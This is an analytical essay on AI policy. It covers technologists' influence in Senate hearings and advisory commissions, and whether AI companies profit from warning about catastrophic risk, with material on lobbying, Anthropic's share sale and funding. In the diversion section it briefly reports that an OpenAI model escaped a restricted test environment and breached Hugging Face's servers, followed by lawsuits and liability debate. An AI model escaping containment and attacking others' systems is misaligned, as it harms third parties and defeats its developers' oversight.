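American lawmakers held a similar debate in public. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach classified the witnesses by affiliation and searched 15 hours of testimony for ideas about AI that industry representatives often used and senators adopted.

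Leach writes that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry," and at one point counts ten of sixteen participants as industry. The study's own list of 21 witnesses is more mixed. Eight belonged only to the technology industry, and another five had partial or past ties to it. The table groups the witnesses by hearing.

| Subject of the hearing | Witnesses | With present, partial or past industry ties |
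|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI | 3 | 3 |
| Principles for regulation | 3 | 2 |
| Legislating on AI | 3 | 2 |
| The future of journalism | 4 | 0 |
| Election deepfakes | 4 | 3 |
| Insiders' perspectives | 4 | 3 |

The third witness on principles for regulation was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, whom the study lists only as an academic. If he and all 13 witnesses with industry ties count as technologists, that group held two-thirds of the seats. The list includes nobody from a labor union or a civil rights organization.

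The differences between hearings don't fit the claim that talk of survival or security is what brings technologists in. Election deepfakes are a present harm, yet three of the four witnesses on that subject ran AI companies. Only the hearing on journalism had no technologists. The news business had its own interests to defend there and supplied three of the four witnesses. Perhaps senators invite the industries with the most at stake, but six hearings are too few to tell.

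Leach also found three assumptions that mostly went unchallenged. The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that AI might one day help cure cancer but could not do so yet. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. Russell estimated the cash value of AI with general human-level abilities at no less than $14 quadrillion.

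The second assumption was that nobody can stop AI. William Dally, chief scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle," and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. The third assumption, which Leach calls AI nationalism, was that American companies' work on AI promotes the country's values and interests. Rijul Gupta, who heads a company that detects deepfakes, warned against copying China's state-driven regulation and contrasted it with America's market-driven tradition. Senator Chris Coons worried that China was building AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party.

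Leach infers that industry supplied these ideas and senators took them up, but the order of the hearings makes that doubtful. Booker spoke of the genie at the first hearing, before Dally testified at the third. Coons also made his remark about China at the first, before Gupta testified at the fifth. The senators could have picked up the ideas from industry elsewhere, but they could equally have held them already. Leach was also looking for understandings that industry dominated, and the study illustrates each one with selected quotations instead of counting how often witnesses and senators expressed or disputed it.

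One exchange shows that technologists can be invited to testify without getting the policy they want. Russell and another computer scientist, Yoshua Bengio, had both signed a 2023 letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. When they testified at the second hearing, Blumenthal acknowledged that some experts wanted a pause but said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush. In the passage Leach quotes, he did not consider whether a pause would be a good idea if it were possible. The pause was the policy most closely tied to the existential-risk frame, but in that exchange its supporters did not overcome the belief that AI was unstoppable.

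### The National Security Commission on AI

Advisory commissions give technologists a more direct role, because commission members write the recommendations. When the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence published its final report in March 2021, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman objected to its membership. The commission's chair, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, said, "We ended up with a representative team of America." In *Six Unexamined Premises Regarding Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, Suchman (2021) describes three groups of members. Some were current or former executives at technology companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Others had worked for defense or intelligence agencies, and the rest were senior figures at universities with large amounts of Defense Department funding.

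Suchman accepts that the members probably had relevant expertise, but objects that they also had an interest in more public spending on AI, which is what they recommended. The final report treated an AI race with China as a fact and did not discuss ways to slow it down. It also rejected American support for a global ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In an interview with Hendrix (2021), in *AI and National Security*, Suchman added that many defense officials do not really understand AI but "assume somebody else does." Suchman offers this as an impression, but if it is accurate, it is an example of technification inside the government.

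Unlike the Senate hearings, the commission had security in its title and mandate, so it is a better test of whether the national-security frame favors technologists. The result is mixed, because the frame brought in company executives but also soldiers and intelligence officials, who would have had little reason to sit on a commission about AI and consumer protection. Suchman lists the members' institutions but doesn't count how many members came from each group or compare them with those of another advisory body. It is clearer who was left out. Suchman wanted room for other approaches to security, such as diplomacy and humanitarian aid, and nobody in the three groups represented them.

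Lilly Pijnenburg Muller, a lecturer in war studies, makes a similar complaint about Britain in an essay for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo. Some British officials called ChatGPT's appearance in late 2022 a "Sputnik moment," and policymakers hurried to fit AI into existing cyber security plans. Muller thinks they relied heavily on technical experts and companies' visions of the future, and that this can narrow debate about AI's wider effects. In the essay, she does not say whom the officials consulted or how often.

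### Who sets the acceptable level of risk

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) argues that technologists are taking over the decision about how much danger the public must accept, which gives them more influence than a voice in the debate would. No legislature or international body has settled how much risk from AI is tolerable. The paper argues that companies and AI safety organizations have filled this gap by appealing to an arms race with China and to speculative existential risks. It argues that this weakens safety standards for military AI, because the supposed need to stay ahead of China is used to justify using systems that established engineering tests would reject.

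Khlaaf and West draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found formal risk analysis. Starr distinguished the size of a risk from its acceptability. Engineers can estimate how many people a reactor might injure, but they cannot calculate whether one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people disabled for a day each. The two are equal if only the total number of lost days matters, but the first is worse if each further day harms the same person more than the last. Starr thought that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with measuring the risk, and that letting experts also make the decision is a sign of autocracy.

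Starr's own career shows how hard it is to keep that line. He recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk people accept in everyday life. In doing so, he judged what risk is acceptable as well as measuring it. This fits his principle only if proposing a limit is different from imposing one and elected officials have the means and confidence to refuse it.

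Expert estimates are harder to separate from policy decisions with AI than with nuclear reactors. A reactor's designers can test its pumps and valves and combine the failure rates to estimate the risk of an accident. Nobody can estimate the risk of extinction from AI this way, so an official who defers to an expert's estimate hands over part of the decision.

Khlaaf and West group together people who often want opposite policies. Those who invoke an AI race and those who warn of extinction may both be claiming authority that belongs to the public, but they are unlikely to push standards in the same direction. Khlaaf and West's alternative also gives experts a large role, because it would hold military AI to the established standards of safety engineering, which earlier specialists helped to write. They defend this on the grounds that elected representatives and regulators took part in setting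 the limits behind those standards, whereas technologists are now setting the limits for AI largely by themselves.

### Whether policymakers listen to anyone else

If technification were complete, legislators would ignore the public on technical subjects. Schiff (2024) tested this in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, using about 4.9 million Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. Schiff sorted them by keyword into three frames, which could overlap. The innovation frame covered economic growth, the ethics frame covered matters such as bias and human rights, and the competition frame covered rivalry with other countries, mainly China.

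Schiff then tested whether Congress said more about AI in weeks when the public did, using a statistical model that allows for trends over time. The table shows how much congressional messaging rose in a week when public messaging was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) higher. The p-value is the chance of finding a link at least this strong if none existed.

| Frame | Congress's usual messages per week | Increase | p-value |
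|---|---|---|---|
| All AI messages | 6.66 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Congress had almost no effect on the public in return. A second model, which estimated effects over the following weeks, showed a similar pattern. Schiff suggests that policymakers may look only to experts on geopolitical and military questions.

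Of these studies, this one comes closest to comparing frames, and its result weakly supports what the critics would predict. Members of Congress sent only 187 messages in the competition frame over three years, so the study could easily have missed a modest public influence. Finding a clear link for one frame and no clear link for another also doesn't show that the public's influence differed between them. Schiff warns that the people who tweet about AI are not typical citizens, and some of them are surely technologists. The study did not measure the influence of experts, and it had no category for existential risk.

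The ethics frame's share of Congress's AI messages grew from almost nothing to about half in three years, with no sign that the public led the change. Academics and campaign groups may have brought ethics to Congress's attention, or journalists may have, since it was also a growing theme in *The New York Times*. Expert influence on Congress can therefore promote concern about present harms as well as about China.

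*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports a field experiment on what gets legislators' attention. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff partnered with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI. They randomly assigned each office an email that told a story, gave expert information, or, as a control, gave only background on the think tank. The emails also differed in frame, stressing either ethics or economic and technological competition. One story was about rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

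The researchers recorded whether anyone clicked on the links or signed up for or attended a webinar. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. The ethical and economic frames also did equally well. Schiff and Schiff (2024) add in a later summary, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, that this was true regardless of party.

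These results count against a strong version of technification, in which only technical knowledge gets a hearing. Legislators were as interested in a story about a wrongful arrest as in a fact sheet. But every email came from the same think tank, so the experiment compared messages, not speakers. A legislator might click on a story about Williams when an AI organization sends it but ignore the same story from a group of tenants or former prisoners. The experiment also measured only clicks, which may not lead to legislation. The emails went out a year before ChatGPT, when state legislators had heard much less about AI. The abstract of *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a later study that surveyed 129 state legislators, describes early American AI policy as apparently bipartisan and asks whether that will last.

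Legislatures with more staff and resources responded much more to such outreach, although the others probably needed the information more. Offices with few staff may depend more on whoever offers to explain AI, often a company or an organization that specializes in the technology.

### Influence without talk of security

Technologists also have great influence when nobody mentions security or survival. Leach cites research by Ari Waldman on privacy, an ordinary consumer issue. At more than 15 Senate Commerce Committee hearings between 2015 and 2020, technology executives presented privacy as a matter of what each person chooses to disclose, a view that requires little of companies. Waldman found that federal regulators also often deferred to industry practice in their guidance.

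Schiff summarizes an older explanation from political science for such cases. When an issue is complicated and few voters care about it, officials and industry settle it among themselves, in what William Gormley called "board room politics." By this account, the frames could strengthen technologists' position by making AI seem more technical, which favors experts, or weaken it by making AI front-page news, because voters who are paying attention are harder to leave out.

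Some of the frames' best-known critics are technologists. While working at Xerox's research center in the 1980s, Suchman joined with computer scientists to found Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which first campaigned against automating the command of nuclear weapons. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's ethical AI team, co-wrote an influential paper on the harms of large language models, including bias and energy use. The Senate subcommittee also heard from Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher whom Leach's list places in AI ethics. Technologists clearly do not share a single agenda, and they can use their knowledge to challenge official claims about security. But people outside the profession may still find themselves excluded from a debate that includes engineers on both sides.

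The case for giving experts weight is strongest on narrow questions, such as whether a safeguard works. The scientists at Asilomar were right to write the containment rules themselves, but wrong to treat containment as nearly the whole subject.

### When the state gives the orders

Security talk can also reduce technologists' independence. A company that persuades a government that its product is vital to national defense gives that government a reason to control it, as the US government's orders against Anthropic in 2026 showed. The atomic scientists were indispensable in building the bomb, but their call for international control of it failed.

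Technologists' influence may therefore rise and then fall. In the early stage, officials need someone to explain the danger, and the people who build the technology are the obvious choice. Later, once the state has its own laboratories, inspectors and classified information, it needs outsiders less and can forbid them to speak. This might not improve public debate, since generals and intelligence officers could replace engineers as the experts nobody else can question. A study would have to cover both stages to avoid exaggerating or missing technologists' gain in influence.

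### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares the same kind of debate with and without the frames. Leach counts witnesses but does not sort the hearings by frame, and Suchman examines a single commission. Schiff compares frames but measures the public's influence, not the experts'. A direct test would compare hearings held by the same committees over the same years, counting who testified under each frame, for how long, and whose proposals reached the final bill. It would count technologists inside and outside companies separately, because a university researcher and a chief executive may want very different laws.

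Researchers should study journalism the same way. They could record whom reporters quote in articles about AI and extinction, China, or employment, and whether each source is explaining how a system works or recommending what the government should do. The recommendations matter more here, since few people object to engineers explaining how systems work.

Witness lists and quotations would still miss some influence. Schiff and Schiff point out that governments have tried to learn about AI through task forces, fellowships and programs that rotate staff between government, industry and universities. A technical fellow in a senator's office may help draft a bill without ever appearing at a hearing. If a private donor with strong views on AI pays the fellow's salary, the donor gains a way to influence policy that the public cannot easily see. A full comparison would record who placed and paid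 such fellows, and whether offices working on security or catastrophic risk had more of them than offices working on other AI questions.

An experiment could better isolate the effect of the frame. Researchers could send legislators the same proposal from an AI engineer, a military officer or a community organizer, and randomly assign whether it presents AI as a threat to survival, a contest with China or a consumer problem. If the first two frames made legislators respond more to the engineer but not to the other senders, that would be good evidence that those frames increase technologists' influence. If legislators responded equally to the engineer under all three frames, something else would have to explain that influence, perhaps the difficulty of the subject or the industry's wealth.

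## Whether AI companies gain from warning about their own products

Unlike most companies, some AI companies tell the public that their own products might kill everyone. Critics on the left and the right suspect that these companies profit from the warnings. Alexander thinks the suspicion is plainly wrong and divides it into three accounts: the warnings advertise the product, they distract from harms the companies are already causing, or they lead to rules that shut out competitors. Critics often make all three charges together, but each depends on a different audience reacting in a particular way, and each predicts different behavior.

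### Three ways to profit from a warning

According to the hype account, executives attract investors and business customers by warning that AI may soon be powerful enough to destroy humanity. Their audience discounts the danger but infers that a system able to outwit humanity could presumably handle routine business tasks, and so buys shares and subscriptions. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, calls this "doom marketing" and credits the columnist Brian Merchant with describing it.

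In the diversion account, a company is in trouble over something it has already done, such as copying authors' work without permission. Its executives talk about a future catastrophe, journalists and legislators turn their attention to that, and the earlier conduct gets less scrutiny. In another version, such talk shifts blame away from the company. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped a restricted test environment and breached the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Ahmadzai argues that talk of AI "going rogue" presents such a failure as the act of an independent agent, when people at the company chose the goals, the safeguards and the pace of work.

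The regulatory capture account depends on legislators acting. In this account, leading companies persuade legislators that AI is too dangerous for just anyone to build, and the legislators respond by requiring licenses, audits and security measures. Much of the cost of complying is the same for every firm. To use invented figures, if compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million could not pay. The start-up would close or sell itself to the larger firm, which would then face less competition.

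The table sets out what each account predicts, with sincere fear added for comparison.

| Account | Who warns | When | Which laws they support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Companies with something to sell | Before product launches and share sales | None that would restrict sales |
| Diversion | Companies under scrutiny | After scandals and lawsuits | Distant or international rules, in place of liability for present harm |
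| Regulatory capture | Market leaders, but not firms trying to catch up | When legislators are considering rules | Licenses and approvals that smaller rivals can't afford |
| Sincere fear | People inside and outside companies, including some who lose by it | When systems become more capable or do something dangerous | Rules that also bind the speaker |

### The critics

Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher, makes both the hype and capture arguments. She told Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that company leaders are "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing how unreliable the systems are. She thinks these leaders lobby for self-regulation to escape liability under existing laws, and calls this regulatory capture. Two days before the interview, leaders of the main AI companies joined Trump at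 the White House to sign voluntary safety standards, which supports her claim that the industry likes to police itself. But voluntary standards don't keep small firms out of the market, so this is capture only in the broad sense of an industry shaping its own rules.

Barrett calls the warnings a "misdirection play." By asking for national or even global rules, which are hard to get, the chief executives obscure the fact that each company could adopt stricter testing by itself. Barrett writes that Amodei should slow down his own company if he believes AI is improving too quickly. Barrett doesn't treat the executives as simple liars. He agrees with the computer scientist Cal Newport, who traces their outlook to esoteric movements in Silicon Valley and finds that it conveniently relieves them of responsibility for damage already done.

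Mulgan (2026), in *The AI distraction machine*, argues that AI companies must say AI will transform the world to raise money, but that the more people believe this, the less sense it makes to leave AI to private companies. Mulgan, a former adviser to the British prime minister Tony Blair, lists seven tactics for dealing with this problem. One is to issue vague statements about existential risk every few years, which divert journalists and politicians from facial recognition, targeted advertising and copyright. Another is to call for regulation in public while lobbying against it in private. His leading example of a vague statement is an open letter from a 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico. The participants included two academics, Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, so company interests can't fully explain the letter.

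David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, makes a similar complaint from the political right. The day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that, as the frontier companies, they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he objected to requests that came with the warning for an antitrust exemption, which he said the companies wanted "so you can form a cartel," and for a government approval process that would replace product liability. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that the fear was "becoming a panic."

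Sacks and Gebru agree on very little else, but both want to rely on existing law. The July cyberattack tests that idea. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) recounts that OpenAI reportedly took nearly a week to realize it was responsible for the breach. Porcaro would apply an old rule of American law that makes people who carry on an unusually dangerous activity, such as blasting with explosives, pay for the damage even if they took every care. OpenAI already faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic has warned that responsibility for what autonomous AI does remains an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026). Senators of both parties want to settle that question by making developers and users civilly and criminally liable, Law360 reports in *Senate Panel Seeks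 To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

Liability works fairly well for damage of this size, because there is a victim who can sue and a company that can pay. It works much less well for the disasters in the warnings, since a company can't pay out more than it is worth and nobody could sue after an extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is likely therefore has an honest reason to want approval before release as well as lawsuits afterward. But that reason doesn't justify replacing lawsuits with approval, which is the part Sacks objected to.

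Regulatory capture can also happen without anyone planning it. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), a libertarian criticism, argues that fear of superintelligence leads to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. The economist Bruce Yandle called the general pattern "bootleggers and Baptists." Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, bootleggers profited from the bans, and the Baptists' sincerity helped the bootleggers. If AI policy works the same way, proving that the people warning about AI are sincere would not answer this criticism.

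### Alexander's reply

Alexander replies that AI experts outside the big companies are as worried as those inside, a claim that rests largely on the survey of researchers mentioned earlier. He adds that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the alleged plots, if real, would be "incredibly dumb."

His evidence for the second point is mostly about Amodei. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei took part in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, about how to reduce the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. The record runs to 62 pages. In a July 2017 podcast, while working at OpenAI, Amodei worried that many organizations would compete to build advanced AI and hoped they could cooperate. The same year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed to OpenAI's executives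 a coalition of laboratories that might eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. Hedley told *The New Yorker*, which Alexander quotes, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

This is strong evidence that Amodei did not invent the fear to sell Anthropic's products, since the company was founded in 2021. It also shows that the 2026 proposal for coordinated pacing closely resembles one he favored nine years earlier, when he had no market lead to protect. It is weaker evidence about the timing and emphasis of his warnings. A person can hold a belief for 13 years and still choose to voice it loudly when that is useful. Rapid improvement in AI or the July cyberattack could explain the louder warnings just as well.

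Whether the plot would be a poor one depends on its purpose. As advertising, a warning of extinction can frighten customers and recruits, anger the government and give plaintiffs useful quotations. If Porcaro's rule applied to AI, an executive's statement that nobody can fully control these systems would help to prove that building them is unusually dangerous. Companies trying to avoid blame would do better to call their products ordinary software. A warning is less foolish as a way to win favorable rules, because it gives legislators a reason to prefer a few large companies they can supervise. A company might try this even though it could fail badly.

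Warnings from unaffiliated experts do little to refute the capture account either, because a company can take advantage of a fear it did not create. Alexander says that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed modern neural networks, belonged to a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he left in 2023 to speak about the danger. Alexander's third example supports him better. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with the other two, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion. He would have a reason to express fear if it were mainly a sales technique, but he says he isn't worried.

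### What the companies lobby for

Lobbying by the companies most associated with the warnings has grown quickly. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its federal lobbying spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million, according to *Financial Times* figures repeated by digi.no in *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* that the two spent a combined record of $3.17 million in the second quarter, when Anthropic alone outspent the chipmaker Nvidia. Google and Microsoft still spent more in the half-year, at about $6.5 million and $5 million. Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, puts Meta's spending at $5.9 million in the third quarter alone.

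POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) links that quarter's increase to the growing prospect of regulation. The timing fits regulatory capture, but companies would also lobby more if they wanted to defeat regulation or secure rules they believed necessary. American disclosure forms don't show which explanation is right, because companies must list the subjects they lobbied on but not the positions they took.

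The companies' public requests are more informative. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout lists immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator only for AI, and a federal law that overrides state laws. She thinks all of them would free AI companies from the ordinary law. Each would help a company that wanted to limit competition or avoid strict state laws. But a company that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown would also need antitrust relief, because competitors who agree to release less of a product are doing what a cartel does, whatever their reasons. Government supervision of the agreement, with limits on its length and on any discussion of prices, would help distinguish a sincere slowdown from an attempt to limit competition.

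Teachout also treats the industry as more united than it is. Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in June 2025. That September, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so Anthropic supported a law that restricted it more than its smaller competitors. This is only weak evidence against the simple form of the capture account, because Anthropic already published safety plans and the law added little burden.

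OpenAI's record looks more like the public support and private resistance that Mulgan describes, except that its resistance was public too. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have required safety measures for models costing more than $100 million to train, saying that such rules should come from the federal government. That position is defensible on its own, but it let OpenAI favor regulation in general while opposing the bill closest to passing.

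In July 2026, Sacks also accused Anthropic of trying to suppress open models, which anyone can download and run, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He said that treating Chinese open models as the product of stolen intellectual property would discourage American developers from building on them. This accusation concerns the national-security frame more than the existential-risk frame. Anthropic's commercial interest and its stated worries both clearly favor restrictions here, so its support for them is weak evidence of which matters more to the company.

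### Anthropic's share sale

The timing of Anthropic's share sale fits the view that AI companies' warnings are hype very well. Amodei published his call for a slowdown on September 12, 2026. Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26 and began trading on November 19 after raising $81.34 billion, a record for a first sale of shares, as Xinhua reports in *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). It sold the shares at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78. They closed about 17% above that price on the first day, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

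Anthropic's prospectus refers to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," as quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Its section on risks is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Neither fact shows that Anthropic was advertising. American law requires companies to disclose risks when they sell shares, and investors may sue a company that omits a danger its chief executive has discussed in public. A long risk section is also weak evidence of advertising, since the one from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company less known for warning of catastrophe, is 50,400 words long.

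The founders' letter to investors is closer to a sales pitch. Ortutay (2026) explains in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic presents the share sale as a step toward reducing the dangers it describes. The founders write that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good" and that they started the company partly to avoid the harm. An investor could read this as a reason to prefer Anthropic to less careful rivals. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing has little about risks to people other than investors, and calls for a second prospectus addressed to the public.

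Nobody can tell from the share price whether the warnings helped. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, up about 1,200 percent on a year earlier, and that growth would attract investors even without warnings about extinction. SpaceX, which also develops AI, raised $75 billion in June with a risk section less than half as long as Anthropic's. The comparison is rough because SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet service. A better test would be to show investors the same accounts with and without the warnings and ask what they would pay.

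### People who left

People who leave AI companies would have little reason to keep warning about AI if the warnings were only a company strategy. Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, four days before Amodei's essay, and said the company was "gambling with our lives." Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in equity. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit that works on making AI safe. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies also endorsed slower development in July 2026, two months before their chief executives took up the idea.

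These departures are good evidence of sincerity, because a false alarm would have cost the speakers money and brought them little reliable gain. But how much Coxon gave up depends on how many of his shares had already vested, and public attention can be valuable too. One person's resignation also doesn't reveal the motives of those who stay. Karpf (2026), a critic of the industry, accepts in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that the people giving the warnings believe them, and says that this "isn't just marketing hype." He adds that their belief is no reason for others to share it.

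Staying at a company does not prove insincerity either. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) argues against the view that worried employees and companies must stop unilaterally and raise awareness. He prefers a worldwide pause. If that proves impossible, he wants the companies that take the danger most seriously to stay ahead, pause together for as long as their lead allows, and spend that time on safety research with very advanced AI. This answers Barrett and Sacks, who ask why the companies don't just slow down, because a company that stopped alone would lose the lead that this fallback needs.

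The programmer Vitalik Buterin replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this plan has much the same effect as an openly nationalist race. In both, people who consider themselves the good side build dangerous AI as fast as they can to stop someone worse from building it first. Buterin doesn't accuse Alexander of bad faith, and his objection is stronger for it, because sincere fear can justify concentrating power in a few companies, the same outcome that critics of regulatory capture expect from greed. The companies' motives also become harder to test, because a frightened company and a greedy one would both keep building.

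### Who pays for the warnings and the backlash

Much of the money for AI safety groups comes from wealthy individuals. The largest funder has been Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is another major donor. Buterin gave cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter asking for a pause. Moskovitz and Tallinn also invested in Anthropic in 2021. So some of the money for warnings from outside AI companies comes from people who have owned part of one, although campaigning to halt AI development hardly serves their financial interest.

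Opponents of regulation have rich backers as well. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 Twitter posts, then sorted them into nine lines of attack. One was that effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with close ties to AI safety groups, is a "doomer cult," and another was that existing liability law could replace regulation. Each line of attack became much more common right after Coxon's resignation. Johnston's list of the busiest promoters includes Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, two political groups with industry ties; Alliance for the Future, which does not disclose its donors; the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; the White House; and the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts.

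Johnston runs a watchdog group that campaigns against AI companies, and he concedes that many of the groups warning about AI are well funded too. His method also can't show how much of the backlash the industry caused. He chose accounts because they were promoting the message, and some of the most active belonged to people with no known industry ties. One would expect a sudden rise after a post with 173 million views whether the cause was ordinary disagreement or a coordinated campaign.

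The industry spends much more on elections than on lobbying. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman, Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. The total covers opposing sides, and the industry's members disagree about whether the public should be afraid of AI. Leading the Future, which Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz fund, supports candidates who favor light regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

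The critics have interests of their own, so rejecting every speaker with a stake in the question would leave few people to listen to. Sacks is a technology investor. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, dismisses stories of rogue AI as expressions of fear that don't lead to realistic policy. He represents the plaintiffs in eight copyright cases against AI companies and would benefit if courts and journalists concentrated on copyright. Alexander cites Kokotajlo's resignation as evidence and has worked with him on AI forecasts.

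### Motive and truth

A claim can be true even if the speaker gains from making it. Smoke alarm companies profit from fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. That gain does make the speaker's word weaker evidence, because the speaker might have said the same thing even if it were false.

An example with invented figures shows how a speaker's incentives affect the weight a warning deserves. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI is seriously dangerous. A company that profits from warnings would issue one 90 percent of the time if the danger were real and 80 percent of the time if it were not. Its warning should raise the listener's estimate only slightly, to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.72), or about 11 percent. Now suppose an employee who stands to lose money by speaking would resign and issue a warning 60 percent of the time if the danger were real and 10 percent of the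 time if it were not. That warning should raise the estimate from 10 percent to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09), or 40 percent.

The second result assumes a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, which has to include honest mistakes as well as lies. If sincere employees would raise a false alarm 40 percent of the time, their warning raises the listener's estimate of the risk to only about 14 percent. Karpf argues that nearly the whole AI safety community belongs to the Rationalist movement, an intellectual circle centered on Silicon Valley. To the extent that he is right, people who resign after years of reading the same arguments may share the same errors, and ten such resignations are weaker evidence than ten warnings from people who reached the conclusion independently.

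## Whether the warnings of catastrophe are accurate

Listeners have to judge warnings of catastrophe before any catastrophe happens. People can judge a weather forecaster by checking, over hundreds of forecasts, whether it rained on about one in ten of the days given a 10 percent chance. Nobody can do this for human extinction, and a year without a catastrophe reveals very little. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe next year at 10 percent and another puts it at 1 percent. A quiet year is 90 percent likely on the first estimate and 99 percent likely on the second, so it favors the second by only 1.1 to 1. If both people repeat their forecasts annually, ten quiet years favor the second by about 2.6 to 1. The lack of a disaster so far is therefore weak evidence against the warnings. Listeners can learn more by asking how well the stated probability fits what is known about AI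 systems, and how well the people who state it have forecast related events.

In 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton had to consider the risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) takes that episode as a model for decisions about AI. Compton's colleagues could use known physics to calculate whether such a fire would keep burning. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a system more capable than any person would behave, so their estimates of the risk of catastrophe depend heavily on judgment.

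### How unlikely a disaster must be before people can ignore it

In *Big bang, low bar*, the Cambridge philosopher Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price was answering a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday and called stories of existential risk fearmongering.

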